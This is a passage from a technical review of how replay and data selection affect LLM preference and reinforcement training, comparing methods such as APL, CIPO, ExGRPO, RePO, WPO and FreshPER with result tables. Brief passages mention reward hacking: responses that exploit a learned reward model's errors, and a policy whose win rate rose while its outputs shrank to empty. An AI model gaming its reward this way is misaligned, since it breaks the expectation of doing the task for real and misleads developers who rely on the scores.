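Most of these studies compare a selection rule with training on the whole dataset. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test for preference pairs, which compared Active Preference Learning (APL) with random selection in online DPO. The policy generated several new responses to each prompt, and each method chose the same number of response pairs for a judge to label. APL first picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, as measured by the average negative log-probability of its responses. From these prompts, it picked the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, which is the size of the scaled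 margin in the DPO loss.

The researchers trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges were three learned reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5, and no humans took part. The same judge labelled the pairs and compared the final policy with its starting point. A selection of the win rates, with the standard deviation over three runs:

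| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% ± 3.2 | 61.5% ± 1.7 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% ± 2.7 | 72.0% ± 1.9 |
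| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 |

In the paper's 27 combinations, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and APL in 10. Each selection cycle, including the training that followed it, took about 20 times as long with APL as with random choice.

APL's best results came from unstable runs like the one in the last row. In that setting, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on tests of general ability with random choice, but barely changed with APL. The win rates in this setting are unreliable, however. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver reward model, the policy's responses shrank until all 16 in a sample were empty, and its win rate still rose above 70%. APL did not prevent large losses of general ability in other settings, including Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on general instructions with the Skywork judge.

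Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that selection adds little. The rule for choosing pairs may also explain the result. DPO nearly ignores a pair with a large margin if the judge agrees with the policy, but gives it almost full weight if the judge disagrees, perhaps mistakenly. Many of the pairs APL chose may therefore have had little effect on the policy or trained it on the judge's errors. Ranking prompts by reward, as Pre-PPO does, would avoid this particular weakness, but the experiment did not test it.

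## Should replay favour failed or successful responses?

A developer who replays whole responses, not just prompts, must choose which to reuse. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with automatic checkers, where replaying successes or recent responses gave the best results. Old failures have been most useful when given to the policy as input for another attempt. For human feedback, there are two small tests with learned reward models, and neither isolates the effect of favouring high-scoring or low-scoring responses.

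### Where the probability goes

Suppose the policy has only three answers to the earlier prompt about the late assignment: a bare apology, an apology that proposes a new deadline, and advice that the user say they were busy. The apology with a new deadline is the best.

A language model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. (It does this token by token, but treating a whole answer as one option keeps the arithmetic short.) If $s_k$ is the score of answer k, then

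$$\frac{\partial\log\pi(y)}{\partial s_k}=\begin{cases}1-\pi(y) & \text{if } k=y\\ -\pi(k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An update that raises an answer therefore adds to its score and lowers every other score in proportion to that answer's probability. An update that lowers an answer does the reverse. With a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, a single update has these effects:

| Update | Bare apology | Apology with deadline | "Say you were busy" |
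|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Raise the apology with deadline | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| Lower "say you were busy" | 71% | 26% | 3% |

Lowering the probability of the bad answer frees about 7 percentage points, but the bare apology gains 11 because it was already the most likely answer. The other 4 points come from the best answer, which was not part of the update.

Now suppose that training has already cut the bad answer to 1%, leaving the bare apology at 66% and the best answer, the apology with a deadline, at 33%. If the developer replays the bad answer, it has almost no probability left to lose, but the update still moves 7 points from the best answer to the bare apology. After five such updates, the bare apology has 98%. The policy has become almost certain of the worse apology, even though the reward for the bad answer contains no information about which apology is better.

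Repeatedly raising the probability of a good answer is safer than repeatedly lowering that of a bad one. The push on an answer's own score has size 1 − π(y), where π(y) is the answer's probability, so it shrinks as a good answer becomes likely but grows towards 1 as a bad answer becomes unlikely.

Multiplying by the importance ratio corrects this, because the ratio shrinks along with the probability. If the bad answer had a probability of 30% when the policy wrote it and has 1% now, the push against it has a thirtieth of its normal strength, and PPO's clipping removes it. But the ratio and clipping usually work token by token. In a failed mathematics solution, the policy may have abandoned only the step where the reasoning went wrong. The tokens before that step still have ratios near 1, so replaying the failure makes those correct steps less likely too.

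### Learning from old failures

The usual argument for replaying failures is that they mark cases the policy hasn't solved. ReRULE, a method for training models to refuse hazardous questions, favours low-reward rollouts for this reason. This approach may suit refusal better than most tasks. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer raises the probability of the policy's other responses to the question, which helps if nearly all of them are refusals but not if most are the same harmful answer in different words.

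Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, found a way to use failures without lowering any old response. Each step of their method, Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), works like this:

1. The policy answers 128 problems eight times each, and a checker marks the answers.
2. The method puts a problem and one of the policy's own answers into a new prompt, and the policy writes eight new responses to it. It does this for another 128 prompts.
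3. The checker marks these as well, and GRPO trains on both sets of responses.

The old answer serves only as input to the policy, and the update raises or lowers the probability of new responses only. Ren and colleagues argue that this also separates near misses from hopeless attempts. A checker gives both a reward of 0, but an answer with a slip in its last line will lead to more correct revisions than one that took the wrong approach from the start.

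They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8% |
| GRPO, 8 responses per problem | 59.8% |
| GRPO, 16 responses per problem | 61.1% |
| CIPO | 64.4% |
| CIPO, only answers from before training | 60.5% |
| CIPO, equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 60.2% |
| CIPO, no extra penalty for spoiling a right answer | 57.4% |
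| CIPO, no preference for problems of medium difficulty | 61.0% |

CIPO generates twice as many responses per step as ordinary GRPO, so the fair baseline is GRPO with 16 responses per problem. CIPO beats that baseline by 3.3 points, less than the 4.55 points that Ren and colleagues emphasise. For code, where tests supplied the reward, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with CIPO scored 1.4 points higher than the best GRPO run.

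In the ablations, a policy that read only answers it had written before training did no better than the fair baseline, presumably because it had stopped making many of the mistakes in them. A constant supply of failures wasn't enough either. CIPO also shows the policy some correct answers, shows it more of them when it starts turning correct answers into wrong ones, and applies an extra penalty each time it does so. Without that penalty, CIPO did worse than ordinary GRPO.

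The policy also became better at fixing mistakes. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, which tests models on critiquing and correcting solutions, it corrected 75.4%, compared with 70.7% after GRPO and 67.6% before training. A developer could try this with human feedback by asking the policy to improve a poor email and scoring the result with a reward model. The penalty would be harder to transfer because it requires responses to be clearly right or wrong.

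### Keeping the successes

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and stores only correct rollouts. Half of each batch is new problems, with eight new responses each. The other half is earlier problems that the policy solved some of the time, each with one stored success and seven new responses. Once the policy solves a problem on every attempt, ExGRPO stops replaying it.

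Putting the stored success in a group with new responses keeps its advantage up to date. If all seven new responses are wrong, the group average is 0.125, so the stored success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125 (ExGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Without the stored success, the seven failures would produce no gradient. If all seven are right, every advantage is zero and the stored success has no effect. The update therefore lowers the probability only of responses the policy has just written, which avoids the danger in the three-answer example.

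A correct answer can still come from bad reasoning. Zhan and colleagues had a larger model judge the reasoning behind correct answers and found that sound reasoning tended to have lower entropy, meaning that the policy was less uncertain about each token. When ExGRPO replays a problem, it therefore picks the stored success with the lowest entropy under the current policy. Without such a filter, replay can reinforce flawed behaviour. In one case, the policy began inserting invalid code into its mathematics answers, which Zhan and colleagues traced to high-entropy rollouts in the buffer.

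The most striking result came from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model that solved few of the training problems. Ordinary GRPO training on fresh responses collapsed, but training stayed stable when ExGRPO replayed the model's few lucky early solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3% on six mathematics tests with ExGRPO, against 45.3% with GRPO. The average gain across five models was 3.5 points, including the Llama model whose baseline collapsed. All these runs used a checker.

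One of the paper's tests suggests that differences of this size could partly be chance. ExGRPO groups problems by success rate and draws most often from the groups near one half, with weights from a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1. Success rates only run from 0 to 1, so the curve is nearly flat over that range, and problems solved one time in eight get 93% of the weight of those solved half the time. Widening the curve to a standard deviation of 1.5 raises that to 97%, which should hardly matter, yet average accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

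Accuracy dropped below that of ordinary GRPO when stored successes accompanied 75% of the problems in a batch instead of half.

Zhan and colleagues also tried ExGRPO with a learned reward model, on about 7,000 chat and instruction-following prompts. The average over three benchmarks rose from 20.0 to 21.7. Because responses couldn't be marked correct, this version chose prompts by how much their responses' rewards varied, and responses by entropy. The result is encouraging for replay with human feedback, but it isn't evidence for favouring high-scoring responses.

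### What favouring correct rollouts does to the average

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* also reports early gains from sampling correct rollouts more often than incorrect ones. This provides better examples and also changes the update in another way.

Suppose the buffer holds four right and four wrong answers to a problem, with GRPO advantages of +0.94 and −0.94. If replay draws them equally often, the average advantage is zero. If it draws three right answers for every wrong one, the average is +0.47. Marek and Ryabinin's drift term shows that a positive average pulls the policy towards the earlier policy that generated the responses. Drawing three wrong answers for every right one gives an average of −0.47, which pushes the policy away from that earlier policy with no natural stopping point.

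Favouring successes therefore resembles imitation, which kept training stable when Sheng and colleagues replayed a whole run. It should help most early in training, while the stored successes are better than what the policy usually produces. Later, imitating them can limit the policy's improvement.

### Recent or high-reward responses

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of the same name (TBA) on summarisation with a learned reward model. In TBA, several processors continuously generate responses and add them to a shared buffer, while another trains the model on samples from the buffer. In the summarisation runs, TBA sampled from the newest responses for about half of the prompts. For the rest, it sampled from the whole buffer and favoured responses with high rewards.

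TBA replaces the usual policy gradient with a loss that has a definite target for each response:

$$\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)^2$$

TBA's loss comes from the same exact solution that DPO starts from. Z(x) is the constant that makes that solution's probabilities add up to 1, and TBA estimates it from 20 responses to the same prompt. The loss is zero when the model gives a response the same probability as the exact solution does. If training pushes the probability of an old failed response below that value, the gradient changes sign and raises it again.

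That floor can be very low. Most of the summarisation training used a β of 0.05. At that value, a summary that scores one point lower than another should be e²⁰, or about 500 million, times less likely relative to the reference policy. Over 50 tokens, this means cutting each token's probability by about a third.

TBA's win rate was 86% with a 410-million-parameter policy and a gold reward model as judge. Bartoldson and colleagues compare this with Noukhovitch and colleagues' earlier results of 86% for PPO, 85% for online DPO and 82% for RLOO. TBA's advantage was speed. In other summarisation runs, it was about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO, and 3.8 times as fast at 2.8 billion parameters.

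TBA's win rate depended heavily on how often it drew from the newest responses. The win rate was 67% when TBA did so for 40% of prompts, 82% for 50% and 80% for 60%. Bartoldson and colleagues report no run in which the older summaries were chosen at random, so it isn't clear whether favouring high rewards helped.

Li and colleagues did make that comparison for RePO, their method for mathematics, which treats recency and high reward as alternative rules and doesn't mix them. They trained on 1,024 problems three times over, with eight new responses per problem each time, and used replay only in the last pass. By then the buffer held 16 earlier responses to each problem. Average accuracy on seven tests depended heavily on which of them the policy trained on again:

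| Stored responses replayed | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Random choice | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| All | 23.8% | 41.5% |
| Most recent | 35.8% | 42.3% |
| Highest reward | 28.4% | 43.6% |
| Most varied rewards | 29.4% | 36.5% |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, replaying the responses with the highest rewards gave the best result for one model and practically no benefit for the other. Replaying the most recent responses helped both. They did not test a rule that favours failed responses.

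Choosing the highest rewards is also partly a way of choosing harder problems. RePO computes advantages for stored responses separately from those for new ones. If at least eight of the 16 stored responses are correct, the rule selects eight correct ones, all their advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. Replay therefore affects only problems with one to seven correct stored responses, and for these the selection also includes some failures.

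These results are also very noisy. The paper's headline result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is an 18.4-point gain over GRPO, from 17.4% to 35.8%. But the run without replay in the table above scored 28.2%, and the gain over that run is only 7.6 points. If two baselines for the same model can differ by almost 11 points, most of the differences between selection rules are too small to trust.

When Li and colleagues also computed the advantages of new and stored responses together, accuracy on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 43.6% to 27.2%, well below ordinary GRPO. ExGRPO combines new and stored responses successfully, but it adds only one stored response to seven new ones, and that response is always correct. In RePO's combined groups, half of the responses were stored, and some of those were failures.

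### Replaying the unexpected results

Yoo and colleagues rank stored rollouts by the absolute value of their advantage, which avoids choosing between successes and failures. They delete any rollouts more than ten training steps old.

Sampling rollouts for replay in proportion to the square root of their absolute advantage favours rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones, because the odd one out in a GRPO group has the largest absolute advantage. For example, a lone success among eight responses is about 2.6 times as likely to be replayed as any one of the seven failures.

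Yoo and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics with a checker, adding one replayed rollout for every two new ones. The scores are averages over five tests and three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Parameters | GRPO | With replay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 11.18% ± 0.19 | 11.79% ± 0.25 | +0.61 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.86% ± 0.10 | 16.46% ± 0.18 | +0.60 |
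| 4 billion | 27.77% ± 0.98 | 29.43% ± 2.25 | +1.66 |

The gain for the largest of these models is smaller than the variation between its runs, so the other two gains are more convincing. A single run of an 8-billion-parameter model with a smaller batch showed no gain. The benefit was larger when the policy had several attempts at each problem (eight or 16, depending on the test). With that many attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 48.9% of problems at least once, compared with 42.0% after GRPO.

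Further single runs at 1.7 billion parameters separate the effects of priority and age. GRPO scored 15.75% without replay, 16.19% when replaying randomly chosen rollouts, and 16.58% when prioritising rollouts by absolute advantage, so about half of the improvement came from replay itself. Raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 lowered accuracy to 15.28%, worse than without replay.

The rule treats successes and failures alike, but it probably replayed mostly successes. In the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, correct answers were the minority in 99% of the groups with the highest priority. The results therefore favour replaying rare successes more than the formula would suggest. As the policy improves, more of the highest-priority groups contain rare failures, and replaying a rare failure strongly lowers the probability of a response that the policy may no longer produce. The age limit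 partly protects against this.

With a learned reward model, the response that scores furthest from the others has the largest advantage, but that score may be wrong. Yoo and colleagues did not test learned rewards.

### Chosen and rejected responses in a preference pair

A preference pair contains both a better and a worse response, so the developer needs to know which one's quality matters more. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) find in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters much more. Performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, and it also rose when they improved both and kept the gap in quality the same. Varying only the quality of the rejected responses changed performance little. DPO learns directly from the preference labels, so the training needed neither a checker nor a separate reward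 model.

Their explanation starts from the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, that policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, everything but $\pi_w$ cancels, so the trained policy matches the distribution of chosen responses and does not improve on it. Two sets of rejected responses can produce similar policies even if they differ a lot where the chosen distribution is close to zero, because the ratio is small there in both cases.

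The three-answer example helps to show why a rejected response does less damage in a pair than alone. In the difference between two log-probabilities, the softmax normalisation cancels, so DPO raises the score of the chosen answer, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves the third score alone. Start again from 66%, 33% and 1%, and replay a pair that prefers the apology with a deadline to "say you were busy". If the scores move by 0.5 each, the result is 55%, 45% and 0.5%. The rejected answer was already almost gone, but the probability moved to the best answer because the pair included it. (In a real network, answers share parameters, so an update would also affect the third score.)

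Pan and colleagues also analyse a form of online DPO in which good chosen responses stay fixed and the policy generates new rejected ones. They show that this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Like ExGRPO, this method reuses old responses only to raise their probability, and lowers the probability of new responses only.

Improving the quality of the chosen responses doesn't always help, though. Tang and colleagues trained on pairs from very strong policies and got poor results, because the responses were too far from anything the starting policy would write. The quality of the chosen response probably matters most among responses the policy could plausibly have produced.

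### Why the recommendations differ

The results come from different tests and baselines, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable from row to row:

| Rule | Reward source | What is replayed | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPO | Checker | The policy's own answers, as text to correct | GRPO with as many new responses, 61.1% | +3.3 points |
| ExGRPO | Checker | Correct rollouts with low entropy | GRPO, 45.3% | +3.0 points |
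| ExGRPO, adapted | Learned | Low-entropy rollouts, from prompts with moderately varied rewards | GRPO, 20.0 | +1.7 points |
| RePO, highest reward | Checker | Eight of 16 earlier responses | GRPO, 28.2% and 38.4% | +0.2 and +5.2 points |
| RePO, most recent | Checker | Eight of 16 earlier responses | GRPO, 28.2% and 38.4% | +7.6 and +3.9 points |
| TBA | Learned | A mix of recent and high-reward summaries | PPO, 86% win rate | None in win rate, but faster training |
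| Absolute advantage | Checker | Unexpected results up to ten steps old | GRPO, 11.2%, 15.9% and 27.8% | +0.6, +0.6 and +1.7 points |
| Better chosen responses in DPO | Preference labels | Pairs with the same rejected responses | Pairs with worse chosen responses | Consistent improvement |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the choice of prompt is separated from the choice of response. A low reward is a reason to return to a prompt, and Pre-PPO uses it this way. But an old success contains much more information about what the policy should write than an old failure does. A developer can act on both points by returning to problems the policy often fails and replaying the few correct answers it has found. ExGRPO does roughly this, as does ranking by absolute advantage while most problems are still hard.

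The choice also depends on the policy's strength. A weak model has few successes, so each one is worth keeping. Once successes are plentiful, mistakes may be more informative, provided that the model still makes them. CIPO's results support this condition, since failures from before training were of little use even as text to correct.

The case for replaying successful responses is weaker when training uses human feedback, because the responses that a learned reward model scores highest include some that exploit its errors. Favouring low-scoring responses is also risky, because each replay would further lower the probability of any good response that the reward model had scored too low.

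No experiment here varies the reward and the age of the replayed responses separately while holding the prompts fixed. A direct test would train on equal numbers of old successes, old failures, new successes and new failures, all for the same prompts. It would need one run with a checker and one with a learned reward model, and a gold reward model or people would evaluate the results. If the three-answer example is a good guide, old failures should do the most harm and new failures much less.

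## Does it help to favour responses the current model would still give?

Favouring stored responses that the current policy would still produce has usually helped, partly because they are closer to that policy and partly because they make updates less noisy. One method that controls the noise in another way has worked well even with very old responses. In preference pairs, it matters most that the rejected response is likely under the current policy, while the preferred response can come from a better model.

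### Labels for what the policy does now

In an early test of the idea, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated robots on comparisons between pairs of short clips of their behaviour. A script that knew the true rewards stood in for a human overseer and picked the better clip in each pair, and a reward model learned from these choices.

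Earlier methods tried to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the most informative clips, such as those on which several reward models disagreed. These rules often did little better than random choice. Hu and colleagues looked for the reason in a simple task, where a point has to cross a square to reach a goal. Both the disagreement rule and random choice mostly picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels for those clips may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the current policy improve.

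To fix this, they chose clips at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. With the same number of labels, the policies learned faster than under two earlier methods on six walking and running tasks, and they also did well on three robot-arm tasks. Performance on the walking and running tasks fell when they drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole buffer, in case some older behaviour was worth exploring.

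The policy itself still trained on old experience, with half of its data drawn from recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer. The robots' algorithm estimates the value of each action separately, so it can learn from an old action without knowing how often the current policy would take it. Policy-gradient methods for language models need that information, so the result applies most directly to the choice of what to label. In RLHF, a reward model trained mostly on an early policy's responses has the same weakness as one trained on places the robot no longer visits.

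### Age, probability and spread

Hu and colleagues used recency as a sign that a clip was in-distribution, meaning the current policy would still be reasonably likely to produce it. For a language model, a developer can compute a stored response's probability under the current policy. The response's importance ratio measures how much that probability has changed, and the spread of ratios across a batch measures how far the batch has drifted.

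The measures can disagree. Suppose a buffer holds three answers, with these invented probabilities for a typical token:

| Stored answer | Age in updates | Probability when written | Probability now | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| An email saying "I was busy" | 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| A poem about the sea | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

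An age limit of ten updates would delete the first answer, which the policy is just as likely to give today, and keep the email, which is becoming less likely. Ranking by current probability would put the email above the poem, because a poem can continue in many ways and each is unlikely. Only the ratio between the current and original probabilities shows that the email is the answer whose probability has changed. But computing this ratio requires the original probabilities, which developers often lack for preference pairs generated by other models.

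### Weighting pairs by their probability

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, designed a method for pairs of this kind, called Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO). It starts from a thought experiment:

1. Pick a prompt from the dataset and have the current policy write two responses.
2. If the dataset happens to contain that pair, keep it with its label. Otherwise, throw it away.
3. Repeat this without end, and train with DPO on the pairs that remain.

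Each stored pair would turn up in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. WPO gets a similar effect without generating anything, by multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma(z)\big]$$

Here z is the scaled margin from the DPO loss, and training treats the weights as constants. The probability of a whole response is tiny, so Zhou and colleagues average over its tokens:

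$$w(y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the vocabulary and equals the average probability that the policy assigns to a token it samples. Dividing by it gives a poem and a factual answer similar weights if both are typical of the policy.

Suppose three tokens are possible at every position, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each probability by the sum of their squares, 0.46, gives 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. A typical 100-token response from the policy uses the three tokens about 60, 30 and 10 times, so its weight is 0.886. If another model's response uses them 20, 30 and 50 times, its weight is 0.433. A pair of typical responses therefore has a weight of 0.78 in the loss, and a pair of the other model's responses has a weight of 0.19.

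In the thought experiment, the second pair would turn up about 10⁶² times less often than the first. Strict resampling would discard it, but because WPO averages over tokens, it still learns from the pair at about a quarter of the strength.

The main tests used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled preferences, with about 63,000 pairs that other models had written. For a second dataset, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt from the starting policy, added one from GPT-4-turbo, and had GPT-4-turbo score all six. The results are win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an automatic judge, with a correction for response length. They are averages over five runs, with the standard deviation:

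| Training pairs | Policy | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other models | Mistral-7B | 20.6% ± 0.7 | 24.4% ± 1.4 |
| From other models | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.2% ± 0.5 | 33.8% ± 1.3 |
| From the policy and GPT-4-turbo | Mistral-7B | 37.9% ± 1.2 | 42.0% ± 1.7 |
| From the policy and GPT-4-turbo | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.2% ± 1.2 | 45.8% ± 1.3 |

The weight helped in every row, but changing the data helped much more. Ordinary DPO gained 16 to 17 points from the second dataset. Some of that gain may come from using GPT-4-turbo to help write and score the responses, since the test also compares the policy with GPT-4-turbo.

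DPO and WPO had nearly the same average scores on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions. But when both were trained on other models' pairs, a judge comparing their answers directly preferred WPO's about 60% of the time. Much of WPO's improvement over DPO came from its correction for uncertainty. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral's win rate was 20.6% with DPO, 22.0% with WPO without the correction, and 24.4% with the full method.

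### Which response has to be likely?

Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Weighting by the rejected response worked about as well as the full method. Weighting by the preferred response did worse than the full method every time, and worse than plain DPO in most settings.

This may be because a rejected response is useful only while the policy still gives it, whereas the policy can improve a lot by learning a good response it rarely gives.

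This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the rejected response hardly matters. They varied how good the rejected responses were, while WPO's weight depends on how likely the current policy is to produce them, and a bad response can be likely or unlikely. Together, the two results suggest pairing an excellent response with a mistake the policy still makes, although Tang and colleagues' results show that the excellent response can't be too unlikely under the policy.

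### The objection to the weight

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) object that WPO uses the wrong weight for simulating fresh data. The correct weight is the importance ratio, which is the current model's probability of a response divided by the original policy's. WPO uses only the current probability, so it is correct only if the original policy gave every response the same probability, which no useful language model does.

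Suppose the old policy gave response A 80% of the time and response B 20%, and the current policy gives each half the time. A large store then contains four times as many copies of A as of B. Importance ratios of 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B would restore the balance. WPO's basic weight is 0.5 for both, so the imbalance remains.

If the policy hasn't changed, the stored responses need no correction, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would still turn the 80:20 mix into 94:6. The sum of squares in the full formula doesn't change this ratio, because it divides both weights by the same number.

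The objection is right in theory, but how much it matters in practice depends on the data. Ackermann and colleagues accept that WPO's assumption may be reasonable when the original probabilities are unknown, as they usually are for public datasets such as UltraFeedback.

They also compared WPO with DPO. Their stored responses came from the starting policy, and a gold reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the final responses against reference answers:

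| Task | Policy | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% |
| Chatbot | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% |

Ackermann and colleagues write that WPO consistently improved on DPO, but WPO was ahead in only three of these six comparisons. Only the first row averages several runs. WPO may have had less to correct here than on UltraFeedback, because the starting policy generated all the responses.

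The theoretically correct ratio is noisy, so Ackermann and colleagues raise it to the power of 0.001 before using it to retrain a reward model. This shrinks a 10⁶²-fold difference between two pairs to about 15%. In practice, the correct weight can therefore vary even less between pairs than WPO's.

### Letting old rollouts fade

For rollouts with stored rewards, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* uses age. Its method, FreshPER, gives each rollout the priority

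$$p=(|r|+\varepsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau},$$

where r is the reward, ε is a small constant, Δ is the rollout's age in updates and τ sets how quickly old rollouts fade. With the default τ of 500, the priority halves about every 347 updates. A 600-update-old rollout with a reward of 3 has a priority of 0.90, slightly below that of a new rollout with a reward of 1.

The exponential form comes from an upper bound on the value of old data. If n stored responses are weighted by their exact importance ratios, they are worth at most $n\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ fresh ones, where KL is the divergence between the current policy and the old one. At a divergence of 1, this bound is 37% of n. The researchers then assume that the divergence grows by the same amount with each update, so they can use a response's age in its place.

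This last step is a rough approximation. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance the policy has moved. If successive updates point in random directions, the divergence grows steadily as the data ages. But Xu and colleagues found that updates on stale data often point in the same direction, in which case the divergence would grow with the square of the data's age.

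The experiments compared FreshPER with training on new rollouts only and with the same replay rule without age decay. All the rewards came from automatic checks, such as an exact match with the answer or the score in a puzzle game. A selection of the peak scores:

| Task | New rollouts only | Replay without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
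| AIME competition mathematics | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, crossing a grid, as text | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| FrozenLake, as images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Both replay methods made two replayed updates for each new batch, so the comparison between the last two columns isolates the effect of the decay. The effect was large on Sokoban, image-based FrozenLake and the search task. Comparing FreshPER with training on new rollouts only is less fair, because FreshPER made three times as many updates per batch of rollouts. Peak scores can also make an unstable run look better than it was.

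Differences as small as the one on text-based FrozenLake mean little, because FreshPER peaked at only 0.266 in a separate test of that task with the same τ of 500.

The tests of τ are the clearest evidence that age and drift are different things:

| τ | Sokoban | FrozenLake, as text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.30 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.336 |
| 1,500 | −0.90 | 0.328 |

At a τ of 1,500, training on Sokoban failed as badly as it had without decay, while FrozenLake results were better than with the default. The researchers attribute this to the policy changing faster on Sokoban. If they are right, developers have to retune an age-based rule for each task, whereas a rule based on the policy's actual probabilities could adjust by itself.

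Age decay also matters only if the buffer holds old data. With a τ of 500, it would barely change the priorities of the rollouts in *Headroom-Drift Replay* or of those within Yoo and colleagues' ten-step limit.

### Is the problem the old data or the noise?

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested whether old responses are less informative or whether the training algorithm fails to use them. They trained policies for mathematical reasoning on responses that were 256 updates old, and ordinary GRPO did worse on these than on fresh responses. GRPO also clipped more tokens as the data got older. Many of the clipped tokens were at points where the policy was choosing between several continuations, and such choices can decide how a solution turns out.

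When the researchers removed the clipping, the policy at first performed better, sometimes as well as with fresh responses. It then collapsed as the noise in the updates grew uncontrollably.

With the clipping removed, training on the old responses temporarily matched training on fresh ones, so the old responses must have contained enough useful information for that. This is the best evidence here that a response can be informative even when the current policy is unlikely to produce it. Because the match didn't last, it doesn't show whether the same responses would support a full training run.

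Zheng and colleagues responded with M2PO, which controls the noise by limiting the spread of importance ratios in a batch. It measures this spread with the second moment of the log ratios, which is the average of their squares. The average is zero when no token's probability has changed and grows quickly when some have changed a lot. M2PO masks tokens to limit this average, instead of applying the same cut-off to each token separately.

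Suppose a batch has 1,000 tokens, of which 980 have a ratio of 1.05 and 20 have a ratio of 1.5. If all have positive advantages, PPO's usual clipping at 1.2 removes the 20. But the average squared logarithm of the ratios is only 0.006, because the other 980 are close to 1. In a batch where every ratio is 1.25, the average is 0.05. A limit on this average set between 0.006 and 0.05 would keep all of the first batch and mask part of the second.

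Policies trained with M2PO only on responses at least 256 updates old performed as well, on average over eight mathematics benchmarks, as policies trained on fresh responses. M2PO also masked far fewer tokens than GRPO clipped. The number of updates alone is a poor measure of how much the policy changed, because the change also depends on the learning rate, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiments.

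### Testing tokens one at a time

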